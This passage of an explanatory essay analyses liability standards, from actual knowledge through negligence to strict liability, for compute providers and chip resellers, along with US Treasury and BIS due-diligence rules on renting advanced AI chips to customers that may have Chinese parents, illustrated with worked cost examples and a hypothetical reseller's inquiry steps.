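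A supplier that breaches its own duty is not automatically responsible to its customer's victims. Thomas wrote that even if the platforms had owed a duty to remove ISIS, breaching it would not have turned their distant inaction into help with the nightclub attack. Similarly, if BIS fined F's reseller for supplying the chips, F's borrowers could not use the fine alone to show that the reseller had helped overcharge them. They would need evidence that it took part in the lending scheme, or a separate claim that it owed them reasonable care.

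## How each standard affects the decision to look

If a company is liable only for what it knows, it has a reason not to find out. Suppose a compute provider is liable for keeping a customer it knows to be dangerous, but not for keeping one it never examined. Every examination costs money and may turn up a fact that the provider has to act on. The willful blindness doctrine reduces the advantage of not looking only for companies that already strongly suspect a problem. Economists of accident law have analyzed how liability rules change what people spend on care and on information, and their method shows how much a company gains from not knowing under each standard.

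### Why put the duty on a supplier at all

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might have prevented but did not commit or chiefly profit from. A compute provider can be a gatekeeper in this sense, since it can stop a customer from running a model on its chips by refusing to rent them.

The usual reason for making one party pay for another's wrong is that the wrongdoer can't pay. Kraakman's *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), a survey of research on employers' liability for their staff, explains that an insolvent employee has too little reason to be careful, and that an employer facing the full damages will try to control the employee. If Firm F has no assets, it is in the same position as that employee. But the survey adds that liability is unlikely to prevent accidents if the party who bears it cannot monitor the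 wrongdoer. A provider has less control over customers than an employer has over staff, so the case for holding it liable depends on what it can see and stop.

### Paying for care and paying for information

In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) takes the social goal to be minimizing the sum of the cost of precautions and the expected cost of accidents. In his example, an accident causes a loss of 100. Its probability is 15 percent with no care, 10 percent with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8 percent with high care, which costs 6. The total expected costs are 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best even though high care prevents more accidents.

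Strict liability leads the injurer to choose moderate care because he pays for both the care and the accidents. Negligence does too if the court sets moderate care as the standard, since an injurer who meets it spends 3 on care and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

In that example the injurer already knows the risks. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) considers an injurer who first has to find them out. According to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), Shavell showed that strict liability gives the right incentive to do so, while the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule. If a court asks only whether a provider took reasonable care given what it knew, a provider that knows little needs to take few precautions. If the court also asks whether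 the provider should have found out more, staying ignorant no longer lowers the standard.

### One provider under five standards

A hypothetical compute provider has 1,000 customers, ten of whom will each cause $1 million of harm. The provider doesn't know which ten. Monitoring everyone would cost $2 million and catch eight of them in time. The provider also sees some warning signs for free, such as a new company placing a very large order. Five of the harmful customers and 45 harmless ones show these signs. Checking a flagged customer costs $20,000.

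To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a check always reveals the truth, that monitoring would catch everyone the checks would catch, and that the provider cuts off every harmful customer it finds. Assume also that victims always sue successfully and that the provider can pay them.

| Choice | Cost of looking | Harm that still happens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
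| Check the 50 flagged customers | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Monitor everyone | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |

Monitoring is best for society, but whether it is cheapest for the provider depends on the standard:

| Standard | Cheapest choice | Provider pays | Harm left with the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Do nothing | $0 | $10 million |
| Willful blindness | Do nothing | $0 | $10 million |
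| Duty to follow up red flags | Check the 50 | $1 million | $5 million |
| Negligence | Monitor | $2 million | $2 million |
| Strict liability | Monitor | $4 million | $0 |

Under actual knowledge, monitoring would cost the provider $2 million and save it nothing, since it owes nothing for harms it didn't know about. Under willful blindness, the provider would also choose not to monitor, as long as the warning signs fall short of a high probability and it takes no deliberate steps to avoid the truth. Under a duty to follow up on red flags, checking them costs $1 million, while ignoring them would expose the provider to $5 million in damages.

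Under negligence, the court would expect monitoring because it prevents far more harm than it costs. A provider that checked only the flagged customers would spend $1 million and owe at least $3 million for the three other customers that monitoring would have caught, so it would do better to monitor for $2 million.

Negligence and strict liability lead the provider to take the same precautions here, but strict liability makes the business more expensive to run. Suppose the provider earns $3,000 per customer, or $3 million in all, before monitoring and liability costs. It keeps $1 million under negligence but loses $1 million under strict liability, which forces it to raise its prices, shrink or close. The business costs society $4 million in monitoring and harm, so if customers pay about what the service is worth to them, it does more harm than good. Only strict liability makes the provider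 pay that full cost.

If monitoring costs more than $4 million, it is no longer worth the expense, and checking the flagged customers becomes the best choice. A court applying negligence correctly would then expect only the checks, so negligence would cost the provider $1 million, the same as a duty to follow up red flags.

A provider can also satisfy a red-flag duty by dropping flagged customers instead of checking them. If it earns only $3,000 per customer, dropping all 50 flagged customers loses it $150,000, while checking them would cost $1 million. Forty-five harmless customers then lose their service. The duty leads a provider to check a customer only if that customer is worth more to it than the check costs.

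### One in ten

Of the 50 flagged customers, five are harmful. The warning sign appears in half of the harmful customers and in one of every 22 harmless ones, so it is 11 times as common among the harmful. But harmless customers outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so the sign raises the probability that a customer is harmful only from 1 percent to 10 percent. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it affects any search for rare wrongdoers.

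Ten percent is hard to call a "high probability". It is well below even "more likely than not", the lower threshold in BIS's abandoned 2004 proposal. A provider that sees one such sign and carries on is therefore probably not aware of a high probability that this customer is dangerous, even though BIS's guidance would call for it to inquire.

Several signs together can change that. If a second sign were equally informative and unrelated to the first, about 55 percent of customers showing both would be harmful. With a third such sign, the figure would be about 93 percent. But warning signs are often related. A start-up may have no website, no trading history and a rented address because it is new, in which case the three signs are little more informative than one.

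The provider is almost certain that some of the 50 customers are harmful. In *Smith & Wesson*, the gun manufacturers knew as much about their dealers, but the Supreme Court required the plaintiff to identify particular illegal sales, so a plaintiff would probably struggle to argue that this general knowledge is enough. The EAR's test also concerns a specific circumstance, such as one buyer's intended use. A provider that suspects all 50 customers equally is not aware of a high probability that any one of them is harmful.

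Another weakness of the high-probability test is that it ignores the size of the possible harm. A 10 percent chance of a $1 million harm justifies a $20,000 check, since the expected harm is $100,000. The check would be worth making even if only 2 percent of flagged customers were harmful. If the possible harm were $1 billion, the expected harm would be a thousand times larger, but the provider would still lack knowledge under the test. Negligence and OFAC's version of "reason to know" handle this better because they depend on whether a careful company would have looked.

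The high threshold does keep a single warning sign from counting as knowledge. Otherwise, the law would treat the provider as knowing that 50 customers were dangerous when 45 were not. That is a poor basis for punishment, and a provider facing it would drop all 50. A duty to inquire avoids this by making the provider liable for failing to check, which it controls, rather than for a belief about the customer that would usually be wrong.

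### When monitoring creates the evidence

The analysis so far assumes that victims always sue successfully, but many would never learn which provider's chips a fraudster used. The provider's monitoring records could help them find out, so monitoring could expose the provider to more lawsuits. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, identified the general problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) and developed it with Kraakman.

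*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) studies companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring lowers a company's expected fines by deterring some employees, but raises them by making the remaining crimes easier to detect. In the paper's example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the government detects one crime in five. With monitoring, three break the law, but the government detects one crime in two. If the fine for each detected crime is *F*, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F* without monitoring and 3 × 1/2 × *F* = 1.5*F* with it. The company therefore won't monitor, and a larger fine increases the difference.

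The invented provider faces the same problem if victims can trace only one harm in ten to it, but its monitoring logs would let them trace every harm that monitoring fails to prevent. Under strict liability, doing nothing would then cost it $1 million in expected damages. Monitoring would cost $2 million, plus $2 million in damages for the two harms it misses. Even if monitoring were free, it would double the provider's expected damages.

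A court might multiply damages by ten to make up for the nine harms in ten that nobody traces. Doing nothing would then cost the provider $10 million and monitoring would cost $22 million. Its cheapest choice would be to check the 50 flagged customers, for an expected $6 million, provided the checks left no records about anyone else. Under negligence, by contrast, the larger damages would make monitoring cheaper than doing nothing. A provider that monitors pays $2 million and owes nothing for the two harms it misses, while one that does nothing expects to pay at least $8 million. With ordinary damages, doing nothing would be cheaper than monitoring even under negligence, because its expected cost would be at most $1 million.

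For this reason, Arlen and Kraakman favor a duty to monitor, investigate and report over plain strict liability to get companies to police misconduct. They acknowledge that a court may set the duty too high or too low, but argue that even a badly set duty will produce some monitoring. For measures that make misconduct harder without making it easier to detect, they generally prefer strict liability, because the company knows better than a court which measures work. A provider's limit on how many chips a new customer may rent would be one such measure.

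Their preferred system combines the two. Penalties start high, and a company that monitors and reports gets a large reduction but still pays something for the harm. OFAC's penalty schedule works roughly this way, since liability is strict and voluntary disclosure halves the base penalty. Arlen told Corporate Crime Reporter that strict liability "will not induce firms to self report and cooperate". The argument was about employees, whom a company can discipline. It applies to customers only where a provider's records are likely to reach plaintiffs or the government.

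Very severe penalties may have a similar effect. Hamdani and Klement concluded that the threat of destroying a professional firm, as happened to the auditor Arthur Andersen, might discourage it from monitoring for misconduct. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) found that mandatory disclosure also leads companies to learn less about their products' risks, though consumers benefit from disclosure of whatever the companies do learn. This trade-off arises when there is no liability or only liability for negligence. Under strict liability, it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory.

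### Providers too poor to pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) pointed out that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because he can't lose more than he has. He found that this weakens the incentive to take care under both strict liability and negligence, but less under negligence, because someone who takes proper care isn't liable.

Suppose the invented provider has only $3 million, and victims can again trace every harm. Under strict liability, it loses everything whether or not it monitors. If it monitors, it spends $2 million and then owes $2 million with only $1 million left. If it doesn't, it owes $10 million. Its owners therefore have no financial reason to monitor, and may pay themselves the money while they can. Under negligence, the provider can monitor, owe nothing and keep $1 million.

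With $1.5 million, the provider can't afford to monitor, so negligence gives it no reason to look either. A duty to follow up red flags still gives it one, because it can pay $1 million for the checks and keep the remaining $500,000. In this case, a provider needs more money under stricter rules before it gains anything by looking. It needs more than $4 million under strict liability, more than $2 million under negligence and more than $1 million under the red-flag duty.

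Other economists dispute that negligence always does better with poor defendants. Shavell's model assumes that care takes effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that if care costs money, as monitoring does, a party that can't pay its debts may take more care under strict liability. An accident would take all its money, so part of what it spends on prevention would otherwise have gone to victims. The invented case doesn't show this effect because its harms are certain. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also argue, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, that defendants who can't pay and defendants whom nobody sues are separate problems, and that negligence may do better or worse than strict liability depending on the circumstances.

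A regulator could instead require every provider to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that this may improve decisions about risk but may also keep out small companies whose business is worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care if the insurer can observe the company's care, and to weaken it otherwise. An insurer could fairly easily confirm that a provider has monitoring software, but would find it harder to tell whether anyone reads the alerts.

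Insurance can also restore the incentive to stay ignorant. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a company that hasn't investigated its risks can insure at an average price. One that investigates may discover that it is dangerous and face higher costs, so a cautious company may prefer not to find out. The information can therefore have negative value to the company, even when it is free, under both strict liability and negligence.

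## What counts as a reasonable inquiry

A duty to investigate works only if the company, and later a court, can tell how much investigation is enough, and the word "reasonable" doesn't settle that. The most detailed official answers that apply to AI come from the Treasury, which restricts investment in Chinese technology companies, and from BIS.

### What the Treasury weighs

The Treasury Department's outbound investment rule (31 CFR Part 850) took effect on January 2, 2025. It covers Americans' investments in companies connected to China that work on advanced semiconductors, quantum computing or certain AI systems. Investors must notify the Treasury of some deals and may not make others. How the rule treats an AI deal depends on what the system is for and how much computing power was used to train it.

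The rule applies only if the investor knew, or had reason to know, the relevant facts. The Treasury judges investors by the information they "had or could have had through a reasonable and diligent inquiry". If an investor skipped the inquiry, the Treasury may find that the investor had reason to know the facts that made the deal restricted.

Suppose an American venture fund is thinking of buying shares in Firm F. The rule lists seven things for the Treasury to consider, as far as they apply:

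- the questions the fund asked F;
- the contractual assurances it obtained or tried to obtain, such as a warranty that F has no Chinese parent;
- its efforts to obtain and consider non-public information;
- its efforts to do the same with public information, and whether what it learned elsewhere was consistent with the public record;
- whether it purposefully avoided learning something relevant;
- any warning signs, such as evasive answers or a refusal to give a warranty;
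- its use of public and commercial databases to check what F told it.

The fund also has to ask about F's model. In its explanation of the rule, the Treasury Department wrote that investors should add up the computing power behind a system derived from other systems. The total for F's fine-tuned model would therefore probably include the original developer's training as well as F's own, and could cross a threshold that F's training alone would not reach. An exception covers fine-tuning another company's model for strictly internal, non-commercial use, but F licenses its version to a lender.

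Commenters on the draft rule wanted more certainty. Some asked for a safe harbor for investors that took specified steps, or for a standard set of questions. Others wanted warranties in the investment agreement to be enough on their own. The Treasury rejected these requests because deals differ too much, and said only that it would consider the totality of the circumstances. A fund that can't get a warranty can therefore make up for it with other checks.

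One commenter asked the Treasury to judge investors only on information they already had. The Treasury replied that this could "incentivize purposeful blindness", the same problem that the actual-knowledge standard created for the invented compute provider. Venture investors also complained that they couldn't read everything public about a company, since much of it is not in English and many deals close quickly. The Treasury answered that the rule doesn't require them to, but that it does expect them to compare a company's answers with commercial databases, as they already do when checking for sanctions or bribery risks.

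The Treasury also declined to promise protection to an investor that believes a false answer. But if an investor makes a reasonable inquiry and still doesn't know the relevant fact, the rule doesn't cover the deal. This is close to the diligence defense in securities law and has the same drawback, which is that the investor finds out only afterwards whether its inquiry was good enough.

A contract can sometimes replace the investigation. An American investor in a foreign fund may not know which companies the fund will buy. The rule exempts that investor if the fund gives a binding assurance not to use the money for restricted deals.

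The Treasury judges the inquiry as of the date of the deal. An investor that later gains actual knowledge of a fact that would have brought the deal under the rule must promptly notify the Treasury, but the rule doesn't treat the investor as knowing what further investigation would have found.

Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. According to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), the existing rule remains in force until the Treasury issues new regulations. The Treasury proposed them on October 22, 2026, and is taking comments until December 7. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban investment in covered Chinese companies that develop any AI system, whatever its purpose or size. The fund would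 still have to find out who owns F, but it would no longer have to work out how much computing power went into F's model.

The Treasury Department's 2026 proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, keeps some of the current definitions and concepts. It also reports that the program received about 100 notifications in its first 21 months. Investors chose to report these deals, so they are little evidence of how the Treasury would judge a poor inquiry.

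### Red flags for chip sales

The Treasury declined to say exactly what a warning sign is. BIS was more specific in May 2025, when it gave chip sellers eleven red flags and seven recommended actions in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Most of them help to answer one of five questions:

| Question | Red flags | What BIS recommends |
|---|---|---|
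| Is the customer a real business? | Little or no presence online; a home address for more chips than one person could use; an office that is only a law firm or a virtual office | Check the date of incorporation and ask a new customer for its business license |
| Does its history fit the order? | No advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls began, or a significant increase since | Check that its line of business fits the order |
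| Who owns it? | The seller can't tell where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters; the address resembles that of a party on a restricted list | Establish the ownership structure up to the ultimate parent |
| Where will the chips go? | No known installation address; delivery to a freight forwarder or bank with no use for so many; a data center that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling or space | Get a written statement from the data center, and ideally visit it or use a certified outside auditor |
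| Who will use them? | A cloud company can't confirm that its users aren't based in China | Get a certificate naming the end user and the intended use |

Some of these signs are much more informative than others. Any AI company founded in the last four years lacks a history of buying chips before October 2022, and most older ones have bought more since. The two history flags therefore cover a large share of honest buyers. People made the same complaint about BIS's proposed red flags in 2004. A data center's failure to show that it has enough electricity is far more informative. Servers holding 1,000 H100s draw more than a megawatt, so few honest buyers would send them to a building that can't supply it, and a visitor can check the power supply. BIS also recommends closer scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more, which could give Chinese companies access to many chips at once.

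The question about a cloud company's users covers people who have no contract with the seller. Nvidia doesn't know Firm F, but it can ask the data center's operator to confirm that its users aren't based in China. BIS also suggests that customers promise to pass the export rules on to their own customers. The operator would have to get its answer about F from the reseller, so the answer would be only as reliable as the reseller's check on F.

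BIS's general guidance lets an exporter rely on a customer's statements if there are no red flags, whereas the Treasury expects investors to compare such statements with other sources even when there are none. The difference is small for chip sellers, because the 2025 list of red flags is so broad that a large order from a new customer will usually raise at least one. A customer's refusal to sign one of the recommended statements may be another.

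### The headquarters of the ultimate parent

One of the 2025 red flags is an ultimate parent whose location the seller can't establish. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the parent's location can by itself decide whether a sale needs a license. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that a seller needs a license to supply advanced chips to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to one whose ultimate parent is based there, even if the company itself operates elsewhere.

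*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) traces the requirement to November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, moved it to another part of the EAR. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Sellers asked whether the older requirement still applied, and BIS said it did. Rosenbaum and Levitt, lawyers at Holland & Knight, advise sellers not to treat the non-enforcement announcement as a "blanket safe harbor".

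A delivery address in Malaysia therefore doesn't show that a chip sale needs no license. The seller has to know who ultimately owns the buyer. If it gets this wrong, strict liability probably applies, so a careful inquiry is useful mainly for avoiding the violation.

The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips they already had until further notice, but it didn't define the term. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in a rule that also requires a license when a data center remotely supplies large amounts of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company.

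### Presuming the answer

Asking questions doesn't help much when the only party that knows the answer has a reason to lie and the company asking can't check. Foundries, the factories that make chips other companies design, were in this position. Often a separate company then packages and tests the chips. Whether a chip needs an export license depends largely on its performance, which the designer knows best.

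In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat it as a red flag if a chip was going into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this was not enough. Chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit. A designer could also order a chip just below 50 billion and have a packaging company build it into a more powerful product. Foundries couldn't always check a chip's performance themselves, because contracts could forbid them from studying the design file and the file doesn't always reveal performance. A chip that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo had apparently ended up in a Huawei processor.

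BIS's solution in January 2025 was a rebuttable presumption. If a foundry or packaging company handles a logic chip made with a sufficiently advanced process, BIS presumes that the chip is above the control threshold. The company then needs a license to send it anywhere in the world, unless it can overcome the presumption. The original rule set out several ways of doing so:

- The chip's designer is on BIS's list of approved designers. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing.
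- The designer is "authorized", which means that it is based in Taiwan or one of a group of countries that BIS considers lower-risk, has no ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country, and agrees to supply information for the foundry to report.
- A packaging company on a second approved list, initially of 24, attests to a low enough number of transistors in the finished product.

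BIS chose facts that the companies could check themselves. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. An approved designer's statements are also more reliable than those of an unapproved one, because the government has vetted the approved designer's export record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion.

For authorized designers, the foundry also completes a vetting form. Its questions include whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. A "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a red flag. Every quarter, the foundry reports to BIS what it sold to each authorized designer. BIS gave this job to the foundries because many companies design such chips but very few can make them. Authorized status was meant to be temporary, and designers who wanted to keep it originally had to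 apply for approval by April 13, 2026. BIS (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, after which an applicant can keep the status for 180 days.

Foundries had asked for clearer rules, and the presumption helps them in one respect. A foundry that meets one of the conditions doesn't have to guess whether a plausible customer is lying about a chip's performance. But the presumption burdens honest designers whom BIS hasn't vetted, because they have to overcome a presumption that their chips are restricted even when nobody has evidence against them.

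BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places that need a license to receive advanced AI chips. It also extended that license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new limits on overcoming the presumption affect designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and the remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

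The approved-packager route was hit hardest, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a South Korean trade newspaper report. Chip companies had used the route to process orders from designers in third countries quickly. The report describes concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry and on Korean packaging companies. Six of these companies, counting Samsung, were on BIS's first list.

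The packaging companies have a reasonable complaint. A chip has the same number of transistors whoever owns its designer, so if an approved packager counts them correctly, a Singaporean startup's small chip is as harmless as Apple's. But BIS justifies the change by saying it wants oversight of companies from certain countries that use factories in third countries. It had already reported in 2025 that Chinese buyers were working through intermediaries and shell companies, which a transistor count can't reveal. Whether that justifies the delay for honest designers depends on how many of the orders came from shell companies, and BIS gave no figure in its summary of the rule. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027.

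BIS could extend the method to other parts of the supply chain. It could presume, for example, that a customer renting more than a certain number of chips has a Chinese parent until the customer proves otherwise. F would then need to convince a government reviewer, or a company the government trusts, rather than a reseller that wants its business. But ownership is harder to verify than the properties of a chip, which a foundry can measure, because F can forge the ownership documents.

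### Six steps for the reseller

The Treasury's factors bind investors, and BIS wrote its 2025 guidance mainly for chip exporters, so neither is a complete guide for a company that rents chips out. Together they still suggest a sensible order of work. Suppose F asks the reseller for 1,000 H100s for a year and says that a Singaporean holding company owns it.

1. Identify the customer. The reseller collects F's registered name, business license, incorporation date and website, and finds out who will sign the contract, pay the bills and use the chips. Companies often go wrong here by checking only the name on the contract, as Extreme Networks did when the orders carried another company's email addresses. F turns out to be a year old, with a virtual office. Many honest startups are too, so this is a reason to keep checking and not yet a reason to refuse.

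2. Trace the ownership to the top. The reseller gets records for each company in the chain and notes where each has its headquarters. The usual mistake is to stop at the first owner. Another is to use the wrong test. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, two blocked people with 30 and 25 percent make a company off limits although neither is its parent. A Chinese parent that isn't blocked raises no problem under that test, but it does under BIS's headquarters test. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the separate BIS rule about owners on restricted lists on hold until January 10, 2027. In F's case, the reseller has to ask who owns the holding company.

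3. Ask about the use. BIS suggests finding out whether the customer will use the chips itself, resell them or offer them to others as a cloud service, and for whom it will train models. A form with a box marked "AI research" is nearly useless, because no later fact could contradict the answer. F says that it is adapting an existing model to price loans. That would normally take far fewer than 1,000 chips, so the reseller asks what the others are for and whether anyone else will have access to them.

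4. Verify the important answers with a source the customer doesn't control. It is easy to compare one of the customer's documents with another and mistake the match for confirmation. BarChris's underwriters had the right questions but took the officers' word for the answers. The reseller orders the holding company's records directly from the Singapore registry instead of accepting F's copies. If they show a Shenzhen company as the owner, F has lied, and the reseller should refuse the order or apply for a license. If they show a Singaporean individual but F wants its invoices sent to Shenzhen, the reseller still has an unexplained red flag and should ask who that individual is acting for.

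5. Record the reasoning. The file should show what the reseller asked and when, what F answered, which red flags came up, how the reseller resolved them, and who approved the deal. Dates matter because an investigator will want to know what the reseller had done by the day it signed. Many files contain certificates but no explanation of why anyone believed them. An employee's email raising a doubt, with no reply, is worse, since it helps to prove conscious disregard. If nobody can write down why the Shenzhen invoices are innocent, the reseller isn't ready to sign.

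6. Recheck when something changes. Companies tend to do this only when a contract comes up for renewal, but the payer, the owner or the law may change first. A reseller that cleared F in April 2026 because its chips were in Malaysia should have looked again after BIS's guidance in May. The Treasury's rule is lenient toward investors after a deal closes, but a reseller goes on supplying its customer every day and can stop. If a Shenzhen company starts paying F's bills in the third month, the reseller should ask why and suspend the service if F won't explain. BIS could treat carrying on regardless as knowledge.

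The size of the order should determine how thorough the reseller is at each step. An identity check and a search of the restricted lists may be enough for a customer renting eight chips for a weekend, while a one-year rental of 1,000 chips easily justifies paying for registry records and a few days of an investigator's time.

An official judging the reseller can ask, at each of the same steps, what an ordinary check would have shown on that date. If F's Singaporean owner was a real person secretly acting for the Chinese parent, the registry, the databases and the signed certificate might all have supported F's story. The reseller would then have a strong defense under any rule that requires knowledge, or even reason to know. It could still owe a civil penalty for the unlicensed supply, but the file would be its best argument for a small penalty.

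## Compute providers

Firm F's reseller rents out chips that it neither owns nor ships, and for years BIS did not treat such rentals as exports. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an H100 could pay a data center abroad to run its programs on one. BIS narrowed this gap in several steps, the largest in November 2026.

### A service, not a shipment

In response to an inquiry about cloud computing, BIS (2009) said that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a foreign customer sent its results abroad, the provider was generally not the exporter. Sending the customer controlled software or a nonpublic technical manual did count as an export.

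BIS made one exception, for weapons. The EAR forbid Americans to perform a service without a license if they know it will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, and BIS held that this rule covered cloud computing. Knowledge had its usual EAR meaning, which includes awareness of a high probability. A provider that strongly suspected a customer of designing missiles had to stop serving that customer, but it had no duty to ask customers questions that might reveal such work.

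BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers use on a US server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software but said there might be an export of technology, so the opinion is only indirect support for chip rentals. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) had already found the logic of the first opinion "a bit at odds" with normal export concepts, since only the customer could get into trouble.

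The 2009 opinion made sense for customers who stored data or ran simple programs on whichever machines were available. It mattered much more once the United States began restricting AI chip exports in 2022. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't obtain the chips themselves.

### The identity checks of 2024

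BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that US providers of computing infrastructure verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal was based on a January 2021 executive order about malicious hacking, so BIS didn't have to classify rentals as exports. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the duty would also have covered the providers' foreign resellers. The rule would have let the Secretary of Commerce exempt some providers and ban or restrict service to customers from particular foreign jurisdictions.

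The proposal would have reversed the 2009 position on asking customers questions by requiring providers to identify every foreign customer, even when nothing looked wrong. Providers would have benefited much less from not knowing who their customers were, because a provider that must collect a name and address can't later claim it had no reason to learn them.

BIS doesn't appear to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy. By then President Trump had revoked a second executive order, from 2023, on which the proposal's AI provisions relied. Even a final rule might not have covered F. The proposal applied to US providers and their resellers, and a Malaysian data center operator is neither unless it resells an American company's service.

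### Training for weapons, and chips for China

In a May 2025 policy statement, which it described as an update to the earlier opinions, BIS (2025) warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons and military-intelligence uses in China and other embargoed countries. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists three situations that could require a license under export law, including the supply of chips to foreign data centers.

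The statement expanded the 2009 exception but kept its main limit. A provider needed a license only if it knew that the model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, and it was not enough that training "has the potential" to do so. An operator that knew F was Chinese but believed F was pricing loans would have fallen outside this license requirement. But after the statement, a provider would have found it harder to argue that it had never considered the danger.

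BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) used licenses differently. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips to users in China, and began to decide case by case. In return, exporters had to meet conditions, several of which concern people who would use the chips from a distance:

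- The exporter gives BIS a description of how the buyer will check its customers and keep out military, weapons and other barred users.
- It lists any intended remote users based in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or with a parent company there.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter verifies that it won't pass on models trained on them to users missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.

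Under these conditions, BIS doesn't have to prove what an exporter suspected, because the exporter must make a statement that BIS can check. But the exporter gets most of its information from the buyer, which wants the chips. The conditions also apply only to users in China and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so a Chinese company might have had a better chance of receiving H200s in Shanghai than its subsidiary had in Malaysia.

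### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

The November rule applies to large rentals whatever the customer is doing, with one exception for recommendation systems. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule uses "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology, so "advanced SI items" are AI chips and the equipment containing them.

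**The knowledge trigger.** According to BIS, the new § 744.24 of the EAR requires a license to export or reexport such chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if there is "knowledge" that they are for a data center anywhere in the world that will give a covered customer, directly or indirectly, a "significant volume" of computing power. A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies only if the exporter or other party has this knowledge at the time of the transaction. BIS decides license applications case by case.

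The license covers moving or transferring chips, not the rental itself. BIS could therefore keep its 2009 reasoning and still control rentals based on the chips' intended use. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows the older position without entirely overturning it. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside the rule, because those chips never left the United States.

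A volume is "significant" if its total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The most common version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At that figure, it takes 759 chips to exceed the threshold, with a total of 12,010,416, though rounding the speed differently could change the number of chips by one. F's 1,000 chips total 15,824,000, well over the threshold.

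TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing. A covered customer that rented 700 H100s for two years would stay under the threshold, while one that rented 800 for a month would cross it, although the first would get 21 times as much computing.

**Linked data centers.** The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a network to work as one. An operator can't stay below the threshold by putting half of F's chips in a second building and connecting the two.

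BIS is less clear about how to count several covered customers in one building, referring to "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in another. If all their chips count toward one total, F could need a license to rent 400 chips because another Chinese company already rents 400 in the same building. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest.

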